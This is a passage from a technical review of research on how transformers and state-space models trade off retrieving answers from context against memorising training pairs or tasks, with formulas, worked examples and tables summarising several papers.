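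The order in which the strategies appear depends on how fast the model learns each one. Which one remains depends on how well each can eventually fit the data and on whether they need the same heads. Capacity has at most an indirect role. The model did store 12,800 label associations, apparently compressed into eight heads.

An ability that a model stops using may remain in its weights. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) examined this in a three-block transformer trained on in-context linear regression, whose ability to handle new tasks rose and then declined. Removing memorised information from the weights reversed roughly half of the decline from its earlier peak, so memorisation had hidden part of the ability rather than erased it.

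### Counting how often each item appears

In both accounts so far, all pairs are equally common, which is rarely true in practice. Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. Their model contains a lookup table, which memorises an answer for each item, and a simplified induction head, which averages the answers in the context. A gate selects between the two for each input.

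The table gets better with every appearance of an item. With A possible answers, after the item has been the query m times, the table's loss exceeds the minimum by about

((A − 1)/2) · (ln m)/m

The retrieval part does not improve in this way. Its error cannot fall below a level that depends on how many labels in the context are irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, there are ten possible answers, the usual answer is right 99.9% of the time, and the context holds eight pairs. The formulas give the following losses, leaving out a smaller term for the table.

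| Predictor | Loss |
|---|---|
| Lookup table, item seen 100 times | 0.22 |
| Lookup table, item seen 1,000 times | 0.04 |
| Lookup table, item seen 10,000 times | 0.01 |
| Retrieval, four of eight labels irrelevant | at least 0.13 |
| Retrieval, one of eight labels irrelevant | at least 0.03 |

Memorising an item overtakes the best possible retrieval after the item has appeared about 200 times if four labels are irrelevant, and about 1,900 times if only one is. Common items reach this point earlier than rare ones, so a model can memorise the common items while it still retrieves the rare ones. This fits the finding by Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues that training on items with word-like frequencies lets a model do both.

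The ideal gate would choose a predictor based on its error on new data, which is unknown during training. Bryan Chan and colleagues show that a gate trained by a gradient method can still perform nearly as well as the better predictor. The model predicts each new training example before updating on it, so each example serves as a test. The average loss then approaches that of the best table. The proof assumes that the table and the retrieval part are separate, and does not cover how the retrieval part is learned.

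The floor on retrieval also comes from an assumption, which in the example amounts to capping the match strength β at 2. A matching item then gets at most about 7.4 times the weight of an irrelevant one. If β could grow freely, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model, the floor would nearly disappear and memorisation would no longer be certain to win.

Experiments with two-layer transformers mostly agree with the theory. With five common and five rare classes, retrieval faded as the training set grew, and it faded sooner for the common classes. When the items were noisier, memorising was harder and retrieval lasted. Another experiment used handwritten characters, with 20 common classes making up 90% of the queries and 1,603 rare classes the rest. Each rare class appeared about 200 times in 100,000 training steps, while each common class appeared that often within about 200 steps. The model used retrieval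 for the rare classes for a while but never for the common ones.

One result goes against the theory. With heavy noise on the character images, a transformer trained only to memorise never outperformed one trained only to retrieve, but the ordinary transformer lost its retrieval ability as the data grew. The theory also does not predict what happens when both methods can be perfect. With noiseless data and a relevant pair in every context, retrieval survived millions of steps on random vectors but declined on handwritten characters, though it did not vanish.

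### Overwriting retrieval in a language model

Bryan Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise where eight people live. Four of the people and their cities had real names, such as Kaitlyn in Kingston, and the other four had invented ones. They then put a contradictory statement in the prompt, for example that Kaitlyn lives in a made-up city called Kjheergg. The original model always gave the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model did so for four of the eight names, gave the memorised city for two, and produced a garbled name for the other two. When the prompt used Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model almost always gave Toronto.

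The experiment shows that memorising a fact can make a model rely less on a context that contradicts it. But it covers only eight facts, all repeated during training, and it is closer to teaching a model to ignore the prompt for certain questions than to the gradual fading seen in the small transformers.

### A model in which storage is never short

The race is clearer in state-space models, an alternative to transformers that read a sequence one token at a time into a memory of fixed size. Most include a gate that makes older content decay, and *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies how the strength of this gate affects the race. The task has K fixed pairs with answers +1 or −1. Each answer in the context is flipped with probability ε, and the model must give the answer shown in the context. A model that memorises the fixed answers is therefore right with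 probability 1 − ε, and only retrieval can do better.

The theoretical model is a simplified version of Mamba, a widely used state-space model. Content that is Δ tokens old counts with a weight α = exp(−Δe^λ), where λ is the gate parameter, so a strong gate means a small α. If the items are orthogonal vectors of length one, the output for the query x_i is

f = (1 + α)(w_x · x_i) + αvỹ

where ỹ is the possibly flipped answer in the context. The weights w_x store usual answers, and the weight v passes on the answer from the context. Let y be the usual answer and u = y(w_x · x_i). Multiplying f by ỹ gives the margin, which is positive when the model is right:

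ỹf = ±(1 + α)u + αv

The sign is plus if the answer was not flipped and minus if it was. The quantity (1 + α)u measures memorisation and αv measures retrieval.

Training starts with w_x and v at zero, where the logistic loss has derivative −½ with respect to every margin. The growth rates of u and v follow from this.

- v affects every sequence, and raising it by one unit raises the margin by α. It therefore grows at a rate of α/2, and the retrieval margin αv at α²/2.
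- u belongs to one item, which is the query in only one of K sequences. Raising it helps with probability 1 − ε and hurts with probability ε, so it grows at a rate of (1 + α)(1 − 2ε)/(2K). The memorisation margin (1 + α)u grows at (1 + α)²(1 − 2ε)/(2K).

The ratio of retrieval growth to memorisation growth is therefore

Kα²/((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

If this exceeds 1, the model learns to retrieve before it memorises. For small α, the critical value is about √((1 − 2ε)/K). With K = 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, this is 0.089, or 0.098 if the factor (1 + α)² is kept. If the content decays by 10% per token, the relevant pair then has to lie within about 22 tokens of the query, or about 45 tokens with 10,000 pairs.

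The factor K arises because every sequence trains v, while each stored answer is trained only when its own item comes up. More pairs favour retrieval here only because they slow memorisation. Capacity is not a limit, since the theory assumes far more dimensions than pairs and the model could store them all.

### Getting out of memorisation

Unlike Nguyen and Reddy's feed-forward network, this model can't bring the loss to zero by memorising. The flipped answers always leave some error, so retrieval keeps getting a gradient and eventually takes over. The wait can be very long. Once the usual answers are in place, v grows at a rate proportional to α, and the gate itself barely moves until v has grown. Tong and colleagues show, for slightly simplified equations, that the time until retrieval dominates is proportional to

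1/(α₀ ln(1/α₀))

where α₀ is the initial value of α, for small α₀. Most of this time passes before v reaches about 1/ln(1/α₀), while α is still close to where it started. The next table assumes a decay of 10% per token.

| Distance from the pair to the query | α₀ | Relative escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 44 tokens | 0.01 | 1 |
| 66 tokens | 0.001 | 6.7 |
| 87 tokens | 0.0001 | 50 |

In a more realistic test, Tong and colleagues trained 24-layer Mamba-2 models on 10,000 fixed pairs whose keys and values were eight tokens long. Each token of a value in the context had a 10% chance of being altered, so memorisation alone could get about 43% of the values completely right. Up to 512 pairs appeared in the context, and the queries asked about the earliest ones, which were furthest away. With the standard initial gate, the model was still at the memorisation level after 100,000 steps. With weaker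 initial gates, it rose above that level, and the weaker the gate, the sooner it did.

### The price of a weak gate

A weak gate keeps irrelevant pairs as well as the relevant one. When items are random vectors in d dimensions, each of the other n − 1 pairs adds a little noise to the output. With no decay at all, the error rate on new pairs is about

Φ(−√(d/(n − 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 128, the error is 16% with 129 pairs in the context and 36% with 1,024. It approaches 50% as the context grows, which for two possible answers is guessing. A softmax can suppress this noise by raising the match strength, but Tong and colleagues' model has no softmax.

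Decay limits the noise but makes the model forget distant pairs. If the gate retains content for about τ tokens, the model can retrieve from up to a distance proportional to τ ln(d/τ), provided τ is much smaller than d. Strong gates therefore generalised better when Tong and colleagues tested the Mamba-2 models on contexts longer than the 512 pairs used in training, with the relevant pairs near the end. No single setting was best for both learning to retrieve and handling long sequences.

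They also fine-tuned Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools described in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, they multiplied the decay rates learned in pretraining by a constant. The prompts listed the most relevant tool first, which put it furthest from the end. Models with weaker gates chose and called the right tool moderately more often, and less often called a tool not on the list. Models with gates weaker than the pretrained ones did better than models that kept the pretrained gates.

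Calling an unlisted tool looks like answering from the weights, so the result fits the theory. But it doesn't isolate the race between memorising and retrieving, because the altered gate was also in place when the models were tested, and a weak gate helps a model remember the start of a prompt whatever happened in training. Gate strength made no clear difference to how well the models handled tool lists longer than those in training, although all of them did better on these lists than a transformer with 2 billion parameters.

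### When capacity decides

Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring whether the part of the network that memorises could fit the K pairs on its own at the threshold, because a sharp threshold in K is not enough to support either one. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer it could, and in Tong and colleagues' theory it is assumed to be able to, so speed sets the outcome in both. Speed also sets the outcome in Bryan Chan and colleagues' account, because their table has room for every item. They measure it in appearances per item.

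Capacity should decide the outcome when the network's weight matrix or feed-forward layer is too small to store the pairs. Nguyen and Reddy's theory allows for this, since I_K then grows without limit and the network always learns retrieval eventually. It predicts the same for some skewed data, though there the limit comes more from the data than from the size of the network. If a pair's frequency falls no faster than in inverse proportion to its rank, the rare pairs that the network has not memorised dominate its loss, and retrieval keeps receiving a gradient.

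The same model can meet both kinds of limit. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, where the model has to deal with K Markov chains instead of K pairs, a first threshold comes from the relative speeds of memorising and generalising. A second threshold, at higher K, probably comes from the model's limited capacity to represent which chain it is seeing.

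## Training on a finite set of tasks: identifying a stored task or estimating a new one

In the competition between memorising and retrieving, the model stored single pairs. Training data can also repeat whole tasks, where a task is a rule that generates complete sequences, such as a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities. If every training sequence comes from one of K fixed tasks, a model can store all K in its weights, use the context to identify which one produced the sequence, and apply that task's rule. It can instead estimate the rule from the context alone. Both methods work on new sequences from the training tasks, but only estimation works on new tasks. *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting* (Lee, 2025) calls the first ability task recognition and the second task learning.

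### A two-state example

Suppose the training data contains K = 2 Markov chains, each with two states, A and B. One chain repeats its current state with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. The context is A A A B B, which contains three repeats and one switch.

The memorising predictor assumes that the sequence came from one of the stored chains. The repeating chain produces these transitions with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 and the switching chain with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009, so the repeating chain is the source with probability 98.8%. Weighting each chain's prediction by its probability of being the source gives a probability of 0.89 that the next state is B.

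The generalising predictor treats every possible chain as equally likely beforehand. After state a, it gives state b the probability

(m_ab + 1)/(m_a + V)

where m_a is the number of transitions out of a in the context, m_ab is the number of those that lead to b, and V is the number of states. Here B has one successor so far, another B, which gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.67.

The example uses a new chain that repeats its current state with probability 0.6, and a context with 50 transitions out of each state, 30 of them repeats. The table also includes versions of both predictors that use only how often each state occurs.

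| Predictor | Probability of B after A A A B B | Probability of B after B, new chain, 100 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, pairs of neighbours | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Generalising, pairs of neighbours | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Memorising, single states | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Generalising, single states | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| True value | 0.90 (repeating chain) | 0.60 |

The memorising predictor is almost right on the stored chain after four transitions. On the new chain it settles on the repeating chain, with an average loss of 0.98, worse than the 0.69 from a coin flip. A longer context corrects the generalising predictor's errors but only increases the weight the memorising predictor gives to the wrong chain. The single-state versions fail because both stored chains visit A and B equally often.

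### Four strategies in one transformer

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 fixed chains with ten states each. A weighted mixture of the four predictors in the table reproduced the networks' outputs almost exactly, with weights that depended on the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the context. They call the memorising predictors "retrieval", meaning recall of a stored chain rather than finding an answer in the context. Performance on new chains improved abruptly at around 64 training chains. With 128 chains, the networks learned to handle new chains after about 600 training steps but later got worse at them, while their performance on the training chains did not decline.

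Gibson and colleagues studied the same task to find out how the network implements each strategy and what determines the boundaries between them. Their main model has two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, and it predicts the next state at every position of sequences up to 256 states long. In every run, the model first learns to predict from single-state frequencies. What it learns next depends on K, the number of training chains.

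| Training chains K | Strategies after single-state frequencies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Identifies the chain from single states, then gradually from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head and generalises, later shifts to identifying the chain from pairs |
| Above about 7,000 | Forms an induction head and keeps generalising |

Identifying the chain from pairs gives the lowest loss on the training chains. With 128 chains, this predictor nears its best performance after about 100 states, whereas the pair-based generalising predictor needs about 10,000 to match it. The difference is plausible because identifying one of 128 chains takes only 7 bits, while estimating a chain from scratch requires determining 90 free probabilities.

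The evidence for these results varies in strength. The formulas for the two pair-based predictors are exact, but the one for the single-state generalising predictor uses an approximate prior. A short calculation shows that, in long contexts, looking back further than one state cannot improve the pair-based generalising predictor. An effective theory explains how the induction head forms in the simplified model described earlier, with an unlimited supply of chains. Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits and measured both thresholds in trained networks, and they interpret these findings with rough arguments and small models.

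### Matching tokens or recognising the chain

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph in which each component sends vectors to later ones. They replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then removed all the unimportant connections together and checked that the remaining circuit still worked, adding or dropping a few connections where this helped.

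The generalising circuit is the induction head. The memorising circuit uses the same first step but then averages over the context instead of matching tokens.

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state to each position.
2. The first feed-forward layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).
3. The second attention layer spreads its attention evenly and averages these codes over the context, giving a vector φ.
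4. The second feed-forward layer combines φ with the current state and outputs the transition probabilities of the stored chain.

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector. The code λ cannot be linear. In the two-state example, if the code recorded only whether the previous state was A and whether the current one was A, both records would average ½ for either stored chain, so they would not separate the two chains. A code that equals 1 when the two states match averages 0.9 for the repeating chain and 0.1 for the switching chain, but computing it requires a nonlinear step. Attention alone can only average, so memorising at the level of pairs needs the first feed-forward layer.

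Several experiments support this reading. Inserting the task vector from a sequence of one chain into the processing of a sequence from another made the network predict with the first chain's transition probabilities. During training, the information that φ carries about the chain's identity rose towards the maximum of log₂ K bits. Linear decoders recovered the chain's identity from φ better than they recovered the pair frequencies, provided K was small enough for the model's size.

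The tracing was cleanest with 32 chains. At 64 and 128 chains, the isolated circuit performed poorly without many more connections, although inserting task vectors still had the expected effect. The memorising circuit probably becomes more entangled in the range where the model generalises first.

A circuit of this type can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a small model that has the encoding, averaging and decoding steps but cannot form an induction head. It matched the pair-based generalising predictor when trained on enough chains, provided φ had at least about 100 components, one for each pair of states. The full transformer did the same when they forced its second attention layer to spread its attention evenly and made the embedding large enough. A transformer can therefore estimate a new rule without matching tokens, but this takes many more dimensions than token matching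 does.

### The lower threshold: which circuit forms first

The lower threshold, K₁* ≈ 94, comes from the same kind of race as in Nguyen and Reddy's task with stored pairs, now between the induction head and the circuit that recognises a stored chain. Gibson and colleagues describe the competition with a simple mixture, in which the network's prediction is

p = θp_a + (1 − θ)p_b

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities that two circuits give to the correct next state, and the gate θ sets their weights. Training raises θ when p_a is larger than p_b. The gradient that reaches each circuit is proportional to its own weight, so the circuit that is ahead gets more training and the other gets less. If the gate learns faster than the circuits do, a small early lead decides the outcome, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

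At K = 94, the researchers trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each one either formed an induction head early or still had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same split.

Alternatively, the threshold may depend on which strategy has the lower loss. As K grows, single-state frequencies distinguish the chains less well, so the loss of the single-state memorising predictor rises and eventually exceeds that of the pair-based generalising predictor. To separate the two explanations, Gibson and colleagues scaled the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state by 0.1, without changing what the network computes. K₁* roughly doubled, although neither strategy's achievable loss had changed. They also gave the network the identity of the chain that generated each sequence, which speeds up memorising, and K₁* rose about tenfold.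 This second test is less clean because the model would otherwise have to infer the chain's identity.

### The upper threshold: when the chains no longer fit

Between the thresholds, generalisation appears and then fades. Gibson and colleagues measured the length of this window from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the pair-based generalising predictor, which is impossible without memorising. The length followed

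Δτ ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−2), with K₂* ≈ 7,000

Under the formula, ignoring an offset in the fit, the window is 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. K₂* is an extrapolation, because no experiment can observe an infinite window.

A separate measurement by Gibson and colleagues gave a similar figure. They counted a chain as memorised if the network predicted its sequences better than the generalising predictor by at least a small margin. When trained on more than about 256 chains, the network memorised only some of them. The memorised share fell as K, the number of chains, increased, along a line that reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

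Something about the network must set this limit, because an ideal memorising predictor would still have the lower loss at these values of K. In the small model with a task vector, adding a layer to the encoder, which turns pairs into codes, barely changed the critical number of chains, but removing a hidden layer from the decoder reduced it about tenfold. Adding components to φ raised it steeply. Constructing a vector that distinguishes the chains therefore seems easy, and the bottleneck seems to be turning that vector back into the right transition probabilities.

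### A trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers a different account, which doesn't refer to circuits at all. It treats training as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use. The network's prediction is a mixture of the memorising and generalising predictors, and the weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γt^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the number of training steps, and α and γ are constants. ΔL is the amount by which the memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, and ΔC measures how much more complex that predictor is. The first term represents accumulated evidence from the data, which grows more slowly than t because a network's loss improves ever more slowly during training. The second term represents a bias towards simple solutions. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data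 for each predictor with several programs and took the size of the smallest file. They raised this size to a fitted power β, which sets how strongly the network penalises complexity.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The evidence term may later overtake it, and the network then shifts to memorising. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

t* = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

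If α were ½, doubling ΔC would quadruple the predicted time of the switch. ΔC increases with the number of tasks, K, because the memorising predictor has to contain them all. The predicted time therefore grows faster than linearly with K. Measurements on a task of drawing balls from urns matched the predicted times except for the last two transitions.

With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula closely predicted transformers' outputs on the urn task, linear regression and classification with stored pairs. It explained 97% of the variance in regression and matched 92% of the network's predictions in classification.

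The formula's close predictions do not establish that the trade-off causes the behaviour, and Gibson and colleagues' experiments raise two difficulties. Slowing one part of the network's learning doubled K₁* without changing the loss or complexity of either predictor, so the formula could account for the shift only through different fitted constants. The two accounts also differ on when generalisation lasts. Under the formula, the network always switches to memorising eventually unless ΔL vanishes, which happens when there are so many stored tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers. Gibson and colleagues' power law diverges at a finite K where memorising would still lower the loss, and they attribute the divergence to the network's limited capacity. Very long training runs near 7,000 chains could help decide between the two accounts, since the formula predicts a late switch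 there and the power law predicts none.

In both accounts, larger networks memorise more. In the urn task, widening the feed-forward layer moved the boundary towards memorising, and the fitted β fell exponentially with the width. In Gibson and colleagues' small model, a deeper decoder raised the critical number of chains. So in these settings, a larger network needs more training tasks to generalise lastingly.

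### Memorising tasks without losing generalisation

Large language models do not seem to face this trade-off. *In-Context Benign Overfitting* (2026) starts from the observation that larger models get better at both pretraining tasks and new ones. The title adapts the term benign overfitting, which describes models that fit even the noise in their training data and still predict well on new data. The paper proves that performance on pretraining tasks and new tasks can improve together in a minimal model of in-context linear regression that involves selecting features. In the standard models of in-context linear regression, by contrast, the ability to handle new tasks emerges as performance on the training tasks gets worse. The trade-off therefore depends on the model and task.

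The two-state example shows that the prediction problem itself does not force a trade-off. Suppose a predictor initially gives a probability of ½ to a new chain and ¼ to each of the two stored ones. After 100 transitions with 90 repeats, 45 out of each state, it gives the stored repeating chain a weight of about 98%, and its predictions nearly match that chain's transition probabilities. If the context instead has 100 transitions from the new chain, with 60 repeats, the two stored chains together have a weight of less than one in a trillion, and the predictor estimates the transition probabilities from the context.

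In the formula from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, the weight on memorising depends on training time and the number of tasks but is the same for every context. The researchers fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so the fit could not show whether the weight changes when a context comes from a new task. A network that adjusts the weight to the context could both recall the training tasks and generalise to new ones. Whether gradient descent finds such a network depends on the architecture and the data. Gibson and colleagues' transformers lost much of their ability to generalise once they memorised the training tasks.

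### Fitting wrong labels inside the context

Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, use the same term differently. Their model overfits the examples in its context, not the training tasks. Some of those examples have wrong labels, which the trained model reproduces when asked about those examples, yet it classifies new examples almost as well as possible.

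Their tasks are two-class problems in d dimensions. Each task has a random vector μ, and an example with label y, either +1 or −1, is x = yμ plus random noise of about unit size in every dimension. The model is a linear transformer with a single trained matrix W, and its prediction for a query x_q is the sign of

Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ W x_q

summed over the n examples in the context. Frei and Vardi analyse the limit of gradient descent on K tasks with correct labels and find that W has properties similar to those of a multiple of the identity matrix. With W equal to the identity, this is the sum Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q) that expresses exact retrieval when the items are orthogonal. If the query duplicates a context example, that example's own term is large, because x · x is about d. If the query is new, the answer comes from the combined small contributions of all the examples.

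Suppose d = 10,000, μ has length 15, and 2 of the 20 context labels are wrong. When the query is one of the two mislabelled examples, its own term contributes about 10,200 toward the wrong label and the other 19 terms contribute about 3,800 toward the right one, so the model repeats the wrong label. When the query is new, the terms add up to about 3,600 toward the right label, with random fluctuations of about 500, so the model answers correctly.

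This needs a signal of intermediate strength. If μ is too long, the other examples outweigh the wrong label, and if it is too short, the fluctuations obscure the signal for new queries. For a fixed, fairly large number of examples and K = d training tasks, Frei and Vardi prove that both properties hold in high dimensions when the length of μ is d^β with β between ¼ and ½. The proof also assumes a much stronger signal in training, with μ longer than a large multiple of √d. Because each test context has its own μ, the model can't answer by recalling a stored task. The number of training tasks matters only because it determines how well W is learned.

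*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) reports follow-up experiments on the same linear model. With 1,500 dimensions, 20 examples and 20% of all labels flipped, a strong signal (μ of length 9) gave 99% accuracy on the context examples and 80% on new queries, which is the maximum because a fifth of the query labels are wrong. With μ of length 1.35, accuracy was about 75% on the context examples and no better than chance on new queries. The training tasks also contained flipped labels, a case Frei and Vardi's theorem excludes.

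They also gave similar problems, written out as text, to two small commercial models, GPT-4o mini and a version of Gemini 2.0. The models often classified new queries more accurately than they recovered the label of a context example. But the researchers hid that label, so the models had to infer it, and the comparison cannot show whether they repeat wrong labels that they can see.

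## Whether retrieval requires feature learning

Most mechanisms described so far depend on feature learning, since training changes what attention responds to. Turnbull and Simon argue that learning in context does not require feature learning, because a fixed-feature learner can handle tasks that were absent from training. They also argue that such a learner generalises only on its way to memorising. Their evidence comes from in-context linear regression with a finite set of training tasks.

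### Regression with K stored tasks

The task comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They draw K weight vectors w₁ … w_K, each with d components, from a normal distribution and keep them fixed. Every training sequence uses one of these vectors, w, and contains n examples followed by a query x_q. In each example, the item x_i is a random vector and its answer y_i is w · x_i plus noise of variance σ². Items and noise are new in every sequence, so only the weight vectors repeat.

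As with Markov chains, a memorising predictor is ideal for the K training tasks and a generalising one for new tasks. Both estimate w from the context and multiply the estimate by the query. The memorising estimate is a weighted average of the stored vectors:

ŵ = Σ_k p_k w_k, with p_k proportional to exp(−Σ_i (y_i − w_k · x_i)²/(2σ²))

The generalising predictor is ridge regression on the context:

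ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the items and y lists the answers.

Suppose d = 1, the two stored tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, and σ² = 0.25. A new task has w = 0.5, and the context contains the example x = 1, y = 0.5. The memorising estimate is 0.96 and the ridge estimate is 0.40. With four copies of this example, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.47. More context again moves the memorising estimate closer to the wrong task, w = +1.

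Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with d = 8 and up to 16 examples per context. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor does. Extra training sequences per task brought the networks closer to memorising below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered this threshold, while additional layers or larger embeddings raised it.

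A network that behaves like ridge regression has not minimised its training loss, because the memorising predictor would have a lower loss on the training tasks. Any theory of generalisation in this task has to explain why training does not reach that minimum.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon's answer uses a known theory of kernel regression. A kernel breaks down into component functions φ_i, each with a positive number λ_i called its eigenvalue. After training on M sequences, the learner has recovered roughly the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + ζ) of the part of its target that lies along φ_i. The number ζ solves

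Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + ζ) + δ/ζ = M

where δ is the smoothing constant. As M grows, ζ falls, so the learner picks up components with large eigenvalues first. Turnbull and Simon apply this to regression in four steps.

1. They consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of two input sequences z and z′ and on their dot product. Such a kernel is close to a sum of powers of z · z′, and they assume that the coefficients of higher powers fall quickly. The ℓ-th power covers products of ℓ input numbers, so the learner fits components in order of degree.
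2. The target is the memorising predictor, because it gives the average correct answer for each training sequence. Its components of degree 2j + 1 depend mainly on the cumulants of the K stored tasks up to order j + 1. Cumulants are summary statistics. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and all higher ones are zero for a normal distribution.
3. Ridge regression is the same kind of predictor for normally distributed tasks, which have no higher cumulants. Most of it therefore lies at degree three.
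4. Up to degree three, the two predictors nearly coincide. A kernel learner that has reached this point generalises. With more data it adds components of degree five, seven and so on, which pull its estimate towards the stored tasks.

With items scaled to length about one, the learner's prediction at the end of the third degree is approximately

μ̂ · x_q + (d/(n + d + 1)) (Σ_i y_i x_i − (n/d)μ̂) · x_q

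where μ̂ is the mean of the training tasks.

In the one-dimensional example, let S = Σ_i x_i y_i. With stored tasks +1 and −1, the memorising estimate is tanh(S/σ²), while the ridge estimate is S/(Σ_i x_i² + σ²). tanh is nearly a straight line for small S and flattens at +1 and −1. A learner that fits low degrees first begins with a multiple of S x_q, which has degree three and the same form as ridge regression when Σ_i x_i² varies little. The next term that depends on S is S³ x_q, which has degree seven and bends the estimate towards the two stored values.

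In this account, a single learner generalises and then memorises, whereas most other accounts of transience involve competing circuits. The number of tasks matters because the higher cumulants of a random set of K tasks shrink roughly as 1/√K, so the later components can add less.

The degree-three prediction only approximates ridge regression. Apart from the contribution of μ̂, it recovers on average a fraction n/(n + d + 1) of the true task vector. This fraction is 54% for d = 5 and n = 7, and 96% for d = 3 and n = 96.

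### Tests without feature learning

In their main kernel experiment, Turnbull and Simon used d = 5, n = 7 and K = 16. Error on the training tasks fell steadily, as predicted. Error on new tasks fell as the learner acquired the degree-three component, and approached that of ridge regression. The experiment stopped at about 50,000 training sequences. The later rise in error on new tasks, towards that of the memorising predictor, is a theoretical curve, which they extend to 10¹² sequences.

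Two choices made this experiment easier. Turnbull and Simon removed every even-degree component from the kernel and made it proportional to the query, so it did not have to use data on useless components. They call it an informed guess that ordinary kernels would behave the same way with enough data. They also rescaled the items so that Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ was the same in every context. Ridge regression then has exactly degree three, which removes the shortfall to 54%.

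To observe transience directly, they trained random-feature networks, which have two layers and keep the first fixed at its random initial values. Such a network approximates a kernel learner but can train on far more data. With d = 4, n = 5 and K = 8, it learned the degree-three component after about 10⁵ to 10⁶ sequences. Beyond roughly 10⁷ sequences, its error on new tasks rose again as it learned the degree-five component, so transience can occur without feature learning.

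Another random-feature network generalised almost perfectly from only four tasks. Turnbull and Simon set d = 3 and n = 96 and adjusted the four tasks to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. The network showed no sign of memorising after nearly 10⁹ sequences, although in theory it eventually would. So a small K does not rule out generalisation if the tasks have a suitable mean and covariance.

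A third test repeated the experiment of Raventós and colleagues with K from 1 to 1,024. The random-feature network's error on new tasks fell until K reached about 64, then came close to ridge regression's error without reaching it. This test gives little evidence about memorising, because training stopped once the network was near the best degree-three solution. Turnbull and Simon estimate that a degree-five solution would have needed at least a hundred times more sequences.

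### Changing the tasks but not their number

The theory also makes a prediction about transformers, which do learn features. If a network memorises through the higher cumulants of its training tasks, removing those cumulants should delay memorisation even when K is fixed. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers with K = 256, d = 8 and n = 16 on three sets of tasks, all with mean zero and the same covariance.

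| Training tasks | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant (size) | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Present | 5.2 to 5.7 | Nears ridge regression, then memorises |
| Symmetric set, reduced fourth cumulant | Zero | 2.4 | Same, but memorises later |
| Symmetric set, fourth cumulant removed | Zero | Below 0.002 | Keeps generalising throughout training |

A symmetric set contains 128 vectors and their negatives, so all its odd cumulants are zero. The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison. The first row differs from both in its third and fourth cumulants, so comparisons with it cannot separate the two effects.

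This result is hard to explain by K alone, and hard to reconcile with the trade-off between loss and complexity in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. A symmetric set takes only half as many vectors to describe, which should make memorising simpler and, if anything, earlier, yet the transformers memorised later. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* also measures task diversity by something other than the number of tasks. It finds that, as diversity rises, transformers trained on linear functions switch from a solution that works only within the training distribution to one that works outside it.

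The experiment doesn't rule out competing circuits as an explanation, because a circuit that identifies stored tasks might be harder to form when the tasks differ only in high-order statistics. Kernel theory also has no counterpart to the limited capacity that Gibson and colleagues say causes lasting generalisation on Markov chains. With unlimited data, a kernel learner memorises any finite set of tasks.

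### Linear attention learns in context but cannot memorise tasks

Much of the mathematical theory of in-context regression concerns a single layer of linear attention, like the one Frei and Vardi use for classification. Its prediction is

(1/n) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ W x_q

where W is the trained matrix. This sum is linear in the answers, whereas the memorising predictor depends on them through exponentials. In the one-dimensional example, linear attention can produce a multiple of S but never tanh(S/σ²). As Turnbull and Simon point out, theories of this model therefore cannot describe a shift towards memorising stored tasks.

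*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that pretraining on a small number of independent tasks is enough for a single linear attention layer to perform nearly as well as optimally tuned ridge regression on new tasks.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, give the exact course of training for a given finite dataset. The prediction is a dot product between the d(d + 1) weights that matter and a vector s computed from the sequence. The loss is then a quadratic function of the weights, and gradient descent in small steps has an exact solution. If training starts at zero, the weight along each principal direction of the data follows

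z_i(t) = (b_i/Λ_i)(1 − e^(−Λ_i t))

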